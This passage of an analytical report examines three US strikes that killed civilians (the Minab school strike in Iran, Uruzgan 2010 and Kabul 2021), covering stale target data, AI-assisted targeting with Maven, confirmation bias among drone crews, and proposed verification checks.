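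According to these accounts, staff reviewed the Minab building several times after it changed, and none of them corrected the database. A last check that relied on the review date would therefore have given false reassurance. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence was up by 2016, and a 2018 image already showed painted walls and playground markings. If those dates are right, even the outdated image showed a school, but someone would have had to look at it and ask what the building was for.

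*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, compares it to an earlier failure. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

### Warnings and the pace of the first day

Three sources told CNN in July that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was badly out of date, Common Dreams reported. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, which repeatedly prompted staff to verify the old information again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Commanders went ahead anyway, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Those two sources said the decision contributed directly to the strike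 on the school.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose a proper second look at one fixed site takes an analyst half an hour, which is an invented figure. Checking a thousand sites would then take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. That is a lot of work for the night before a war, but a fairly small job for a headquarters with several months' notice. Former officials told ProPublica that the order to draw up plans for Iran probably came months earlier. The final order for an extensive assault came only in late February, which may be why the work piled up at the end.

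The warnings also matter legally. Just Security's analysis, published before CNN's July report, argued that using years-old data on a fixed site, when unclassified imagery showed the change, is hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. The disagreement over whether attackers must look a second time hardly matters here, because the people planning the strike clearly had a duty to verify the target the first time. The analysis considered a criminal case against commanders unlikely unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building. Warnings that a whole list is old are not that specific, but they make it harder for a commander to say that nothing suggested a need to check. That would help support a charge of dereliction of duty, a lesser military offence that the analysis considers more realistic.

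### What Maven did and did not do

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that in Iran Maven also picked out the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed courses of action. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in the country, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents, and The Decoder repeats reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

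Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound would probably have come from a list that analysts had built up over decades. They attributed the mistake to people who missed changes in the imagery and public evidence of a school. The school was therefore probably not a generated target as defined here, even though people used AI tools to handle it.

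Bloomberg's September investigation complicates that story. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article, summarises it. Officials involved in the unreleased review described old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as failures that compounded each other. Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the school. (The newsletter's headline goes further than its contents, since the Pentagon has not officially blamed anything.)

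Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, looks for anything that would disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition is not an admission of fault, but it does suggest that Palantir was able to build the check some officers thought they already had.

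The human and software explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People put the wrong label in the file and left it there. Faster software then reduced the time in which anyone might have become suspicious, and apparently gave some staff reason to think the checking was happening elsewhere. Albergotti's sources describe a gap in the review process that could allow this. Human reviewers look over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but computer-vision software, the tool best suited to finding changes, compares new images with old ones only if a reviewer notices an anomaly and asks for it.

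Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the fault lies in how the Pentagon designed the decision process, whatever tools it used. Her argument is persuasive for Minab, where an internet search could have prevented the strike. But Maven may still have made a difference, because a process that might handle 50 old files in a day can fail with 1,000.

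Public evidence may never show exactly what the software contributed. Discussing a 2024 strike in Iraq, a US military spokesperson told Airwars that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. There is also little evidence so far that more AI will reduce such errors by itself. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.

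### The people who were no longer there

Until early 2025, around 200 people worked on a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, set up under a 2022 plan. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme is gone. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one, though the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

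Former staff say they would have started months before the war by mapping where Iranian civilians live, work and travel. They would also have updated the no-strike list, which names schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped that work there. It isn't publicly known whether the school was on the list.

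Bryant lost his job in these cuts and has criticised them ever since, so he is not a neutral source. But his own account gives a reason for caution about blaming the cuts, because he says people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he was still there. The analyst's note had already sat unread through the programme's best years. More staff would have made it more likely that someone found the school, and a person whose whole job is looking for civilians is more likely to wonder about a painted playground than one whose job is to produce targets. But the team would still have needed a way to get its finding into the database that Central Command used.

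Critics of the programme said that the law of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that extra oversight might make commanders slow to act. The existing rules at Minab included positive identification and legal review, but a military lawyer working from the wrong code would have seen a naval building and had no reason to object.

### What should expire, and when

A single expiry date for a whole target file would not work well, because the facts in it go out of date at very different rates.

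| Fact in the file | How fast it goes out of date | What renews it | At Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the building is for | Months to years | New imagery compared with old, plus maps and local listings | A school by 2016 at the latest, coded as military in 2026 |
| Who usually uses it, and when | Weeks, and it varies by hour, weekday and season | Several days of observation, or a timetable | Pupils and teachers on a Saturday morning |
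| Whether the target is still there | Years for a pier, hours for a ship, minutes for a person | A fresh identification | The base was still next door |
| Who is there now | Seconds to minutes | A live view | Parents arriving early to collect children |

The first row takes the least effort to renew and is the easiest to neglect, since a building's function usually hasn't changed since anyone last checked. That is a poor reason to skip it on a long list, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one building in fifty changes its use each year. The chance that a given building has changed after *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.02*t*). If the files are ten years old, that is about 18%, so a list of 1,000 targets would contain around 181 wrong descriptions. It would contain about 20 if the files were one year old, and about 5 if they were 90 days old. Many of the changed buildings would be empty or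 still military, but a commander can't tell which ones without looking.

The age of a target entry has to be counted from the date of its evidence. If it is counted from when someone last opened the file, every review that changes nothing makes old information look new, and staff apparently reviewed the Minab building repeatedly without changing its entry. The person renewing an entry should also have to write down what the building is used for now and how they know. Under that rule, no one could have renewed the Minab entry just by confirming that the roof in the picture was in the right place.

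The warnings in the Pentagon's platform left the target available, so it goes forward if a busy officer does nothing. An expiry rule would take the target off the list, and nobody would attack it unless an officer acted. Warnings are also less useful when they are common. If half the Iranian targets carried an alert about old data, the alert on the school gave commanders almost no information about the school in particular. They could only check all the flagged targets or approve them all.

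On the first day of a war, some old entries will describe air defences that could shoot down aircraft that afternoon, and an expiry rule with no exceptions might keep a commander from striking them. So the rule needs a narrow override, in which a named senior officer approves one target at a time and gives a written reason why it cannot wait for a check. An officer could write that reason for a radar that is tracking aircraft. It is harder to see what anyone would have written for a two-storey building that had stood beside a naval base for years. "Expediency" is a reason for skipping 1,000 checks at once, and it loses most of its appeal when officers have to take targets one at a time. Palantir's new checks will produce more flags, but commanders can bypass those too unless a flag takes the target off the list until somebody resolves it.

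### Which check would have caught it

A recent satellite image would probably have been enough to show that the site was a school. The courtyard was full in December 2025, and any image from the last several years shows the fence, the entrances and the sports field. An analyst would have needed only minutes to compare a recent image with the 2013 view or look up the address on a map. The Decoder mentions a proposal to automate part of this check by comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That seems a good use of software because it is fast, it works on fixed sites, and a false alarm takes little time to review, though it would miss a school that no map shows.

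An hour of drone observation on a school morning would also have worked, because the camera would have shown hundreds of small figures arriving and filling a yard. But an hour on a Friday, the Iranian day of rest, would have shown an empty building, as would an hour on most summer days. A drone over a defended coast in the first hours of a war is also harder to arrange than a satellite image, and no force has enough drones to spend an hour on each of 1,000 sites. Observation makes more sense as a second step, for buildings that the easier comparison has left in doubt.

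Even a careful collateral damage estimate would have failed, because it relies on the file to identify each building. Suppose a hypothetical school of 10,000 square feet lies entirely within the inner half of the weapon's radius, and the table gives 25 people per 1,000 square feet for a school by day. The estimate is 10 × 25 × 1.0 = 250 casualties. If the same building is coded as a naval store, the estimate is zero civilian casualties. Had the school been labelled correctly and the strike meant only for the base, the estimate would have been far over any plausible limit by day but close to zero at night, so planners could have attacked the base after dark.

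Even a correct file would not have covered everyone who died. The seven parents came because the war had begun and the school had called them, so they would not have appeared in any timetable or density table. Only a live view in the last 15 minutes would have shown them at the gates, and by then the missiles were probably in the air. It is still unknown whether anyone could have acted between the first missile and the second. Just Security's analysis raises the question of whether staff released the later missiles after a fresh look or had programmed them all in advance. With less than a minute between impacts, a person would have had almost no time to see the yard, understand what had happened and stop the next missile.

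## Uruzgan, 2010: hours of drone observation that misread a civilian convoy

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan, a province in southern Afghanistan, and killed between 15 and 23 civilians. American aircraft had been watching the vehicles for almost four hours, whereas planners at Minab relied on an old file. The Uruzgan strike did not involve AI, and the trained people watching the convoy misidentified it.

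The US military later released most of its investigation, including 57 interviews and a transcript of the drone crew's conversation. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, calls it the only public record of a drone crew at work during a live operation. That makes the Uruzgan strike unusually useful for studying how prolonged observation can lead to mistakes, though one strike can't show how often this happens.

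### The night at Khod

At about 3:00 a.m., a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with about 50 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a bomb workshop. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory, reconstructs the wait that followed. The team had orders not to search before 6:15. While it waited, it picked up Taliban radio messages calling fighters to gather for an attack. The ground commander, a captain, had reason to believe the messages because fighters had ambushed his team on an earlier mission as it left the helicopters, wounding five of his soldiers.

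Then his men saw headlights to the north. At 4:54 the crew of an AC-130, a gunship escorting the team, found three vehicles five or six kilometres away, heading south. The team's air controller, who spoke to the aircraft for the commander, replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". Holder points out that nothing linked the vehicles to the radio messages except that both were in the same area.

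The gunship's infrared sensors showed people only as hot spots, so its commander asked for a Predator drone with a better camera. The Predator's pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator sat at an air base in Nevada. Within minutes the pilot reported "definite tactical movement". After the gunship left to refuel at 5:34, the Predator was the only aircraft following the convoy.

The vehicles carried more than 30 people from poor villages in the next province. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, they included men hoping for work in Iran, students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and families visiting relatives or doctors. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they drove together in the dark because the road crossed Taliban country. When they stopped, some of the men kept watch, and at dawn the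 passengers prayed. The crew took the lookouts as a sign of a military force and the prayers as a sign of the Taliban.

By 6:40 the vehicles had turned west and were no longer approaching Khod. The ground commander thought two noisy F-15 jets had frightened them off, but the camera operator had seen them heading west before the jets arrived. The crew and the controller began to ask whether the convoy was "flanking", or circling round to attack from the side. An investigator later asked the controller whether the passengers could have done anything to prevent the strike, and the controller answered "travelled north".

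At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. A sergeant at Kandahar had recently measured the vehicles' straight-line distance from the US team as 12.8 kilometres, more than twice the distance when the gunship found them.

### How children became adolescents

Screeners are analysts who watch drone video at a separate site and report what it shows to the crew. That night's screeners worked at Hurlburt Field in Florida. Their chief, a civilian employed by the contractor SAIC, oversaw six enlisted analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations*. She typed their observations into a chat room. The coordinator in Nevada read them aloud, the pilot radioed them to the air controller, and the controller told the ground commander. The commander had left the bulky video receiver behind, and the Predator crew did not know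 he couldn't see the footage.

*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the next instalment of Gregory's essay in Geographical Imaginations, compares the chat messages with what the pilot passed on. At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV. The camera operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call children but not rifles, and asked why they had not written "possible child". At 5:38 they reported two children, again with no qualifier in the version later read to investigators. The pilot then radioed the controller about a possible rifle and "two possible children".

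The pilot told investigators that the crew would add "possible" whenever it was unsure of a screener's call. That is reasonable if applied evenly. But the screeners had already called the rifle "possible" and had been definite about the two children, so the pilot's message presented both identifications as equally certain.

Two minutes later, the screeners saw a man help a child into the SUV. The crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of the pickup and, without asking the screeners, told the controller about the "potential use of human shields". Gregory says it is impossible to know whether the crew was reinterpreting the screeners' message or describing something else.

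The crew at first called the passengers "individuals" and "guys", but from about 5:34 it called them MAMs, short for military-aged males. The rules of engagement did not contain the term, and Holder argues that US forces generally treated anyone the term covered as a fighter unless something proved otherwise.

The last change came at 7:38, while the convoy stood still for repairs. The pilot reported 21 military-aged males, no women and two possible children, and the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about 12 years old, and the pilot passed this on as "early teens". The screeners agreed on "adolescents" and then cut the number of possible children to one. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

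Ambiguous wording played a part, so the crew did not simply overrule the screeners. The screeners' chief told the investigation that she had chosen "adolescents" herself, after judging the children to be between 7 and 13, the Los Angeles Times reported. The controller told the same investigation that he took an adolescent to be a 15-year-old, "a young adult". The screeners in Florida could therefore use the word for a child of seven, and the controller in Khod could take it to mean someone old enough to fight.

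At about 7:10 the chief screener, who was following the vehicles on a digital map, wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the US team to be flanking it. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot did not pass on the screener's view, and later defended "flanking" as the conservative call because it protected the soldiers on the ground. He considered that soldiers might die if he missed an attack, but not that the passengers would die if he mistook them for attackers.

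### The look that worked

The helicopter crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The Predator crew reported women within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25.

Several things had hidden the women and children until then. Infrared video shows heat, not colour, and the camera operator often went back to it even after sunrise. The camera also had a very narrow view and, when the vehicles were moving, mostly followed the leading pickup. The passengers riding in the open on that pickup were all male, while the women and children sat inside the other two vehicles. Gregory notes that the crew spent much of the morning debating whether an SUV was a jeep, a Chevrolet or a Ford Explorer, probably because it could see and recognise vehicles more easily than people.

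The ground commander had asked for helicopters rather than jets because their crews could identify people much better. But he wanted to surprise the convoy, so the controller told the helicopters to stay out of earshot until the attack. The crews also arrived ready to shoot, because the commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request that reached them described troops already in a fight. A low pass beforehand might have revealed the civilians, though the women may have become visible only after the first explosions drove them out of the vehicles.

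The death toll remains uncertain. Elders from the victims' villages named 23 people, while American investigators identified 15 or 16. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Most early press reports put the toll at 27.

### How much the crew explains

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision to attack, and badly defined terms. He criticized the crew most harshly, writing that it had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. He also found that the two command posts took 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal,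 who commanded the NATO and US forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement.

Most accounts focus on the crew, which is easy to do given the transcript. In it, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown while fording a river, and the camera operator called the convoy a "sweet" target. McHale wrote of a bias towards using force, and one of the Florida analysts told him that the crew's desire to attack interfered with its assessments.

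In *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, a paper in the journal *Ethnographic Studies*, Holder warns against treating that transcript as a record of the whole operation. It contains everything the crew said to one another, but other people's words only when they spoke on the crew's radio channel. It therefore includes every ugly joke the crew made in Nevada but nothing the ground commander said to his own men. Holder also shows how easily outsiders misread it. Shortly before the strike, the camera operator told the coordinator to remember "Killchain!", which the writer Andrew Cockburn took as a reminder to focus on the attack. According to the crew's safety observer, it meant typing that word in the chat room so that people would stop posting unnecessary messages. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who ran a second investigation that covered only the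 crew, thought McHale had overstated its part.

Gregory's reconstruction supports Otto's account of where the mistake began. The controller had called the vehicles bad about 15 minutes before the Predator found them. The ground commander had his own reasons to expect an attack, including further intercepts and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages. An inexperienced night officer at Kandahar watched the video without waking his superiors. A colonel at Bagram who had not looked at a map believed the convoy was still approaching Khod and pressed for a strike.

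The crew did not originate the idea that the convoy was hostile, but it was partly to blame because the best evidence against that idea had to pass through it, and it failed to pass on much of that evidence or passed it on in weaker form. A direct line from the screeners to the controller might have changed much more than replacing the pilot with a more courteous one who shared the same belief.

### Confirmation bias, step by step

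Confirmation bias, which investigators also named as a cause of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, can occur without anyone lying or wanting civilians dead. At Uruzgan, it affected judgments at several points.

The controller had asked the Predator crew to find weapons, so they searched for weapons, and nobody asked them to find out whether the passengers might be families. In his 2021 report, Holder uses the phrase "achievement of compliance" to describe how the crew and controller worked through what the rules required for a strike (weapons, adult men, threatening movement) without asking who the passengers were. When the crew talked about positive identification, they mostly meant spotting a rifle.

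Holder's account closely fits the transcript. He adds that the possibility of civilians never came up, which is true of the people on the recording but not of everyone involved. Staff at Kandahar and the screeners both doubted the flanking story.

The bias also affected how people interpreted unclear shapes. When the crew could not see weapons, the pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes. The crew would have treated a visible rifle as evidence of an attack, so by this reasoning no result of the search could have cleared the passengers. In more than three and a half hours, the observers positively identified three weapons, which would have meant little in a country where AK-47s are common. Nobody found any weapons in the wreckage.

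Finally, it affected what people passed on, as the handling of the children and the flanking message shows. This step matters most to a commander without a screen, who can allow for a report he knows is biased but not for a message he never received.

Experiments have reproduced parts of this pattern. The oldest is *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp. He gave 32 judges, a quarter of them working clinical psychologists and the rest students, a real man's life story in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five options, so guessing would score 20%. Their accuracy rose from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Reading a life story is very different from watching a convoy, but the experiment isolates the effect of more information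 on confidence.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner studied a problem closer to the ground commander's in *Expert Decision Making in Evolving Situations* (1989). They asked trained US Army intelligence analysts to judge which route an enemy would take, then gave them new reports, some supporting the first judgment and some contradicting it. The analysts tended to grow more confident whichever route they had chosen. They gave more weight to supporting reports and often dismissed contrary ones as enemy deception, much as the Predator pilot explained away the missing rifles. This was a paper exercise, so it can't show how large the effect is under fire.

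In a more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers control a simulated armed drone with a robot as a decision aid. Images marked as enemies or civilians flashed past, one of them reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer decided whether to fire. The robot then randomly agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could change the decision. When the robot disagreed, volunteers reversed most of their decisions, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. When it agreed, they grew more confident.

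They were not trained crews and had seen each image for less than a second, so deferring to a second opinion was fairly sensible. The Predator crew instead resisted its advisers, perhaps because it had already held its view for some time when they contradicted it. But agreement had a similar effect on the crew. After one weapon sighting, the pilot remarked with satisfaction that he would make a call and then find that the screeners had written the same thing. McHale found that the screeners had made only one weapons call without prompting from the crew, so most of that agreement did little to confirm what the crew thought it saw.

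### Why another hour may not help

A long watch can make a crew more certain without making it more accurate. In an example with invented figures, a crew starts with even odds that a convoy is hostile. It then notices ten suspicious things, such as lookouts, a group prayer and vehicles keeping together, and judges each to be 1.5 times as likely in a hostile convoy as in a civilian one. If the ten signs were independent, the odds would rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a 98% chance that the convoy is hostile.

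But if all ten signs share one cause, that these people are travelling as a group through dangerous country, they are worth roughly as much as a single sign, and the chance is 60%. A screener then reports children, which the crew should consider ten times as likely in a civilian convoy.

| How the crew treats the evidence | Chance of a hostile convoy before the report of children | Chance after it |
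|---|---|---|
| Counts ten related signs as one | 60% | 13% |
| Counts them as ten separate signs | 98% | 85% |
| Counts them separately and treats the children as fighters | 98% | 98% |

The same report should nearly settle the question for the first crew, but it lowers the second crew's confidence only somewhat. If the second crew watches until it has counted twenty such signs, its estimate after hearing about the children is 99.7%, so the extra hour has made the crew harder to correct.

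Longer observation does help when it can reveal something that would look different if the belief were wrong. The direction of travel should have been such evidence, because a convoy rushing to reinforce fighters at Khod would be unlikely to spend two hours driving away from it. But once "flanking" became an explanation, only a turn to the north would have counted against an attack. Pattern-of-life observation has the same weakness if nobody decides beforehand what a harmless pattern would look like.

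### A check that could have changed the decision

Soon after 8:00, some people at Kandahar questioned the target. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer, watched the footage and advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. He saw no sign of hostile intent, the convoy was moving away, and he reasoned that anyone who looked like a child in such poor video must be quite young. He recommended a show of force. Another unit offered Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles, ideally without firing, so that soldiers could search them and question the passengers. The staff agreed to the plan.

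The ground commander knew nothing about it. His satellite phone was probably off to save its battery, so Kandahar would have had to reach him through the chat room, the Predator pilot and the controller. He told McHale that he had reported his intention to attack between 8:20 and 8:30, but the investigators found no record of the report. The day officer at Kandahar said that if he had received one, his staff would have stopped the strike.

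Stopping the convoy would have served as a last check, because it would have shown who was inside the vehicles. It was also risky, because armed men might have shot at the helicopters or scattered. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at Kandahar said 35 to 45, and one of the helicopter pilots said about three hours. Even on the shortest estimate, a helicopter could have stopped the convoy well before it reached Khod, and could still have fired if the passengers had turned out to be fighters. McHale's finding that the strike broke no rules is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, given that somebody had offered to verify this one.

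A more modest change would have been to let the chief screener speak directly to the controller, though that would have added another voice to a busy channel. She told McHale that it was not her job to second-guess commanders, so somebody would have had to make it her job and have her say aloud, before release, what the video would look like if these were families. Families would probably travel close together at night, post lookouts when they stopped, pray at dawn, have children with them and keep driving away from the fighting, all of which the screeners had seen by 7:10.

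## Kabul, 2021: a child on the video two minutes before launch

On 29 August 2021, a day before the last American troops left Afghanistan, a US drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard near Kabul airport, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. People rather than software had picked the car and followed it for eight hours, twice as long as American aircraft watched the convoy at Uruzgan. A child appeared on the video about two minutes before launch, but nobody in the strike cell, the team running the attack, noticed.

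### A warning about a white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber at an airport gate had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, and commanders expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said at a briefing on 17 September that leaders at the airport had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them contradictory, in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, would use a white Toyota Corolla.

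That description was nearly useless on its own because the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, as Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out. So as many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K planners. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer at Nutrition and Education International, a California aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's inquiry, which The New York Times sued to obtain. The table compares the analysts' conclusions with what reporters learned about his day.

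| Time | What the drones showed | What analysts concluded | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The car stops at the watched compound and a man hands over a bag | Contact with ISIS-K, and possibly a bomb in the bag | Collecting his boss's laptop from his boss's home |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load containers into the boot at another compound | Explosives | Taking water home from the aid group's office |
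| Through the day | Many stops, with men getting in and out carrying bags | An "erratic route" to avoid security cameras | Driving colleagues to and from work |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a walled courtyard and someone shuts the gate | A likely staging place for the attack | Arriving home |

Analysts judged one package to be explosives because of its "careful handling and size", but people also handle laptops carefully. By bad luck, around the time the men unloaded bags and jugs at 11:19, the strike cell received a report that an ISIS-K leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. But the pages also record a stop at a Taliban checkpoint, which someone carrying a bomb for ISIS-K, an enemy of the Taliban, might have avoided.

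A senior official told The New York Times, for its September article *In US Drone Strike Evidence Suggests No ISIS Bomb*, that the drone team was not aware of any water containers. McKenzie's timeline and the released pages both mention jugs. The team evidently saw the containers but never seriously considered that they held water.

The warning about a white Toyota may well have been accurate. The next morning, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. McKenzie maintained that the compound belonged to ISIS-K, but the Times found that it was the home of Ahmadi's boss. The military never tracked the Corolla it was looking for. McKenzie said limited resources had kept his forces from following anyone else as closely as they followed Ahmadi.

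### Two minutes in a courtyard

The car reached Ahmadi's home at 4:51 p.m. and the missile hit it at 4:53. McKenzie said the strike cell chose that moment because the car was stationary, which made civilian casualties less likely, and because it was about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. The cell also set the missile to explode inside the car. According to Khan, the team expected the courtyard's high walls to keep the blast away from pedestrians.

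These were real precautions, and they protected people in the street. They did nothing for anyone inside the walls, where four related families lived.

Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*, described about 25 minutes of footage from two drones, which the Times obtained by suing. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, had reviewed the strike for the Pentagon and timed some events by counting back from the launch. The journalists counted back from the explosion. A shudder in one drone's picture suggests that it fired about 21 seconds before the explosion, so both sets of timings can be put on the same timeline.

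| Time | What was there to see | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2½ minutes before impact | A short figure in white beside a taller one in black, as the car backs in | Nobody in the strike cell |
| About 70 seconds before | Figures moving in the courtyard, while the laser range finder comes on briefly | The cell reported two men in all |
| About 30 seconds before | Four adults and two children, as the range finder comes back on and stays on | The cell still had two men |
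| About 21 seconds before | The picture shudders, probably at launch | |
| Last seconds | Someone opening the car's front passenger door, and children possibly inside | The CIA, whose warning came too late |
| Within 20 minutes after impact | Signs of civilian casualties | Analysts, who told officers and members of the strike team |
| Two to three hours after | Three dead children, on a frame-by-frame review | Analysts, then two senior commanders |

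The child Said placed at "about the two-minute point" before launch is therefore probably the short figure in white. The later count of four adults and two children comes from what he told the Times, as Just Security reported it.

The strike cell thought one man was in the car and another was beside it. If Said's later count is right, the cell missed both children and two of the four adults. Overhead video flattens people's height, which makes it hard to tell a child from an adult, but that doesn't explain why the cell missed two adults. More likely, the people watching were concentrating on the car.

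In a statement to Central Command's investigators, one officer described taking the people in the courtyard for part of the plot, mainly because someone shut the gate behind the car and someone was "running in the courtyard". Relatives told the Times that some of the children rushed out to greet Ahmadi, and that one got into his car. Nobody has publicly identified the runner, but it may have been a child. If so, the cell saw evidence of a family and treated it as evidence of an attack.

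### A job that nobody had

Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious", and Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes him as saying that "you have to be like, no kidding looking for it". He had weeks to study the footage, while the operators had minutes. He said this in the operators' defence, and it is a fair point about them as individuals. But as far as anyone has made public, nobody in the cell had the task of looking that hard for a child.

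Between 4:51 and 4:53, the operators had to keep the car in view, measure the range, confirm the decision and fire. Just Security asks why, after two decades of complaints that airstrikes were killing children, the cell had no trained person there to look for them.

Such an observer would need a narrow job. Once a strike became likely, the observer would watch the whole site instead of the target, keep a running count of everyone there, and treat anyone of unclear age as a possible child. Before release, the observer would compare that count with the crew's. In Kabul, the observer's count would have been six and the crew's two, and a mismatch that large is a reason to stop even if nobody can yet tell how old the extra four people are.

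Separating the check for civilians from the attack also helps to counter confirmation bias. Experiments on that bias would predict that a person who has followed a supposed bomber for eight hours will tend to see someone running towards the car as an accomplice. An observer who doesn't know the story has no reason to expect an accomplice. It would be difficult to keep the story from anyone in a small, tense operations room, but an observer at another site could remain unaware of it.

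A second observer needs a direct line to whoever can order the attack and the authority to make that person wait. Without the direct line, the crew could water down the observer's reports, as happened at Uruzgan.

A strike on a residential courtyard should be presumed unreasonable unless there is evidence that no civilians are there. The usual objection is that an observer with this brief would stop almost every strike in a city, because Kabul is full of walled houses with families in them and nearly any small shape on blurry video might be a child. That objection assumes a strike is reasonable unless somebody spots a civilian. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten such homes have a child in them late in the afternoon, and that a two-minute look from above would reveal the child half the time. If the look shows no child, there is still about an 82% chance that one is there. McKenzie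 said the strike team was convinced that the area was clear. Two minutes of video could not have justified that, so the conviction must have come largely from the belief that the house was a staging place.

No observer would have seen everyone, because some of the children were fatally wounded in rooms beside the courtyard, out of the cameras' sight. But one visible child would have been enough to show that the cell was wrong about the house.

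Even if the cell had noticed the child, Article 57(2)(b) might not have required it to cancel the strike. A commander who sincerely believed that the car held a bomb meant for a crowded airport could have judged the expected deaths not excessive, especially three days after a bomber had killed more than 180 people. The child mattered more as evidence about the target. Bombers may have children, but a man whose children run out to meet him has probably come home from work, and that would have cast doubt on how the cell had interpreted his whole day.

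Geographical Imaginations (2023) reproduces an account by the commentator Scott Ritter of a strike in Nangarhar province a day or two earlier. The personnel watching the drone video reportedly waited until an ISIS-K planner's wife and children had left the compound. They then used a version of the Hellfire missile that kills with blades instead of an explosion. If that account is right, the same command could spot a family and wait for it to leave. But the people watching in Nangarhar apparently knew who lived there. The commanders in Kabul did not know Ahmadi's identity when they began following him, so they had no reason to expect his children at the door.

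### The warning that came after launch

A CIA drone was also watching the car. Three people familiar with the events told Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand (*CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*) that just after the launch, the agency urgently warned that civilians were probably in the area and that children might be in the car. The missile hit seconds later. The Times later confirmed that the CIA's drone had shown children, possibly in the car, moments before impact.

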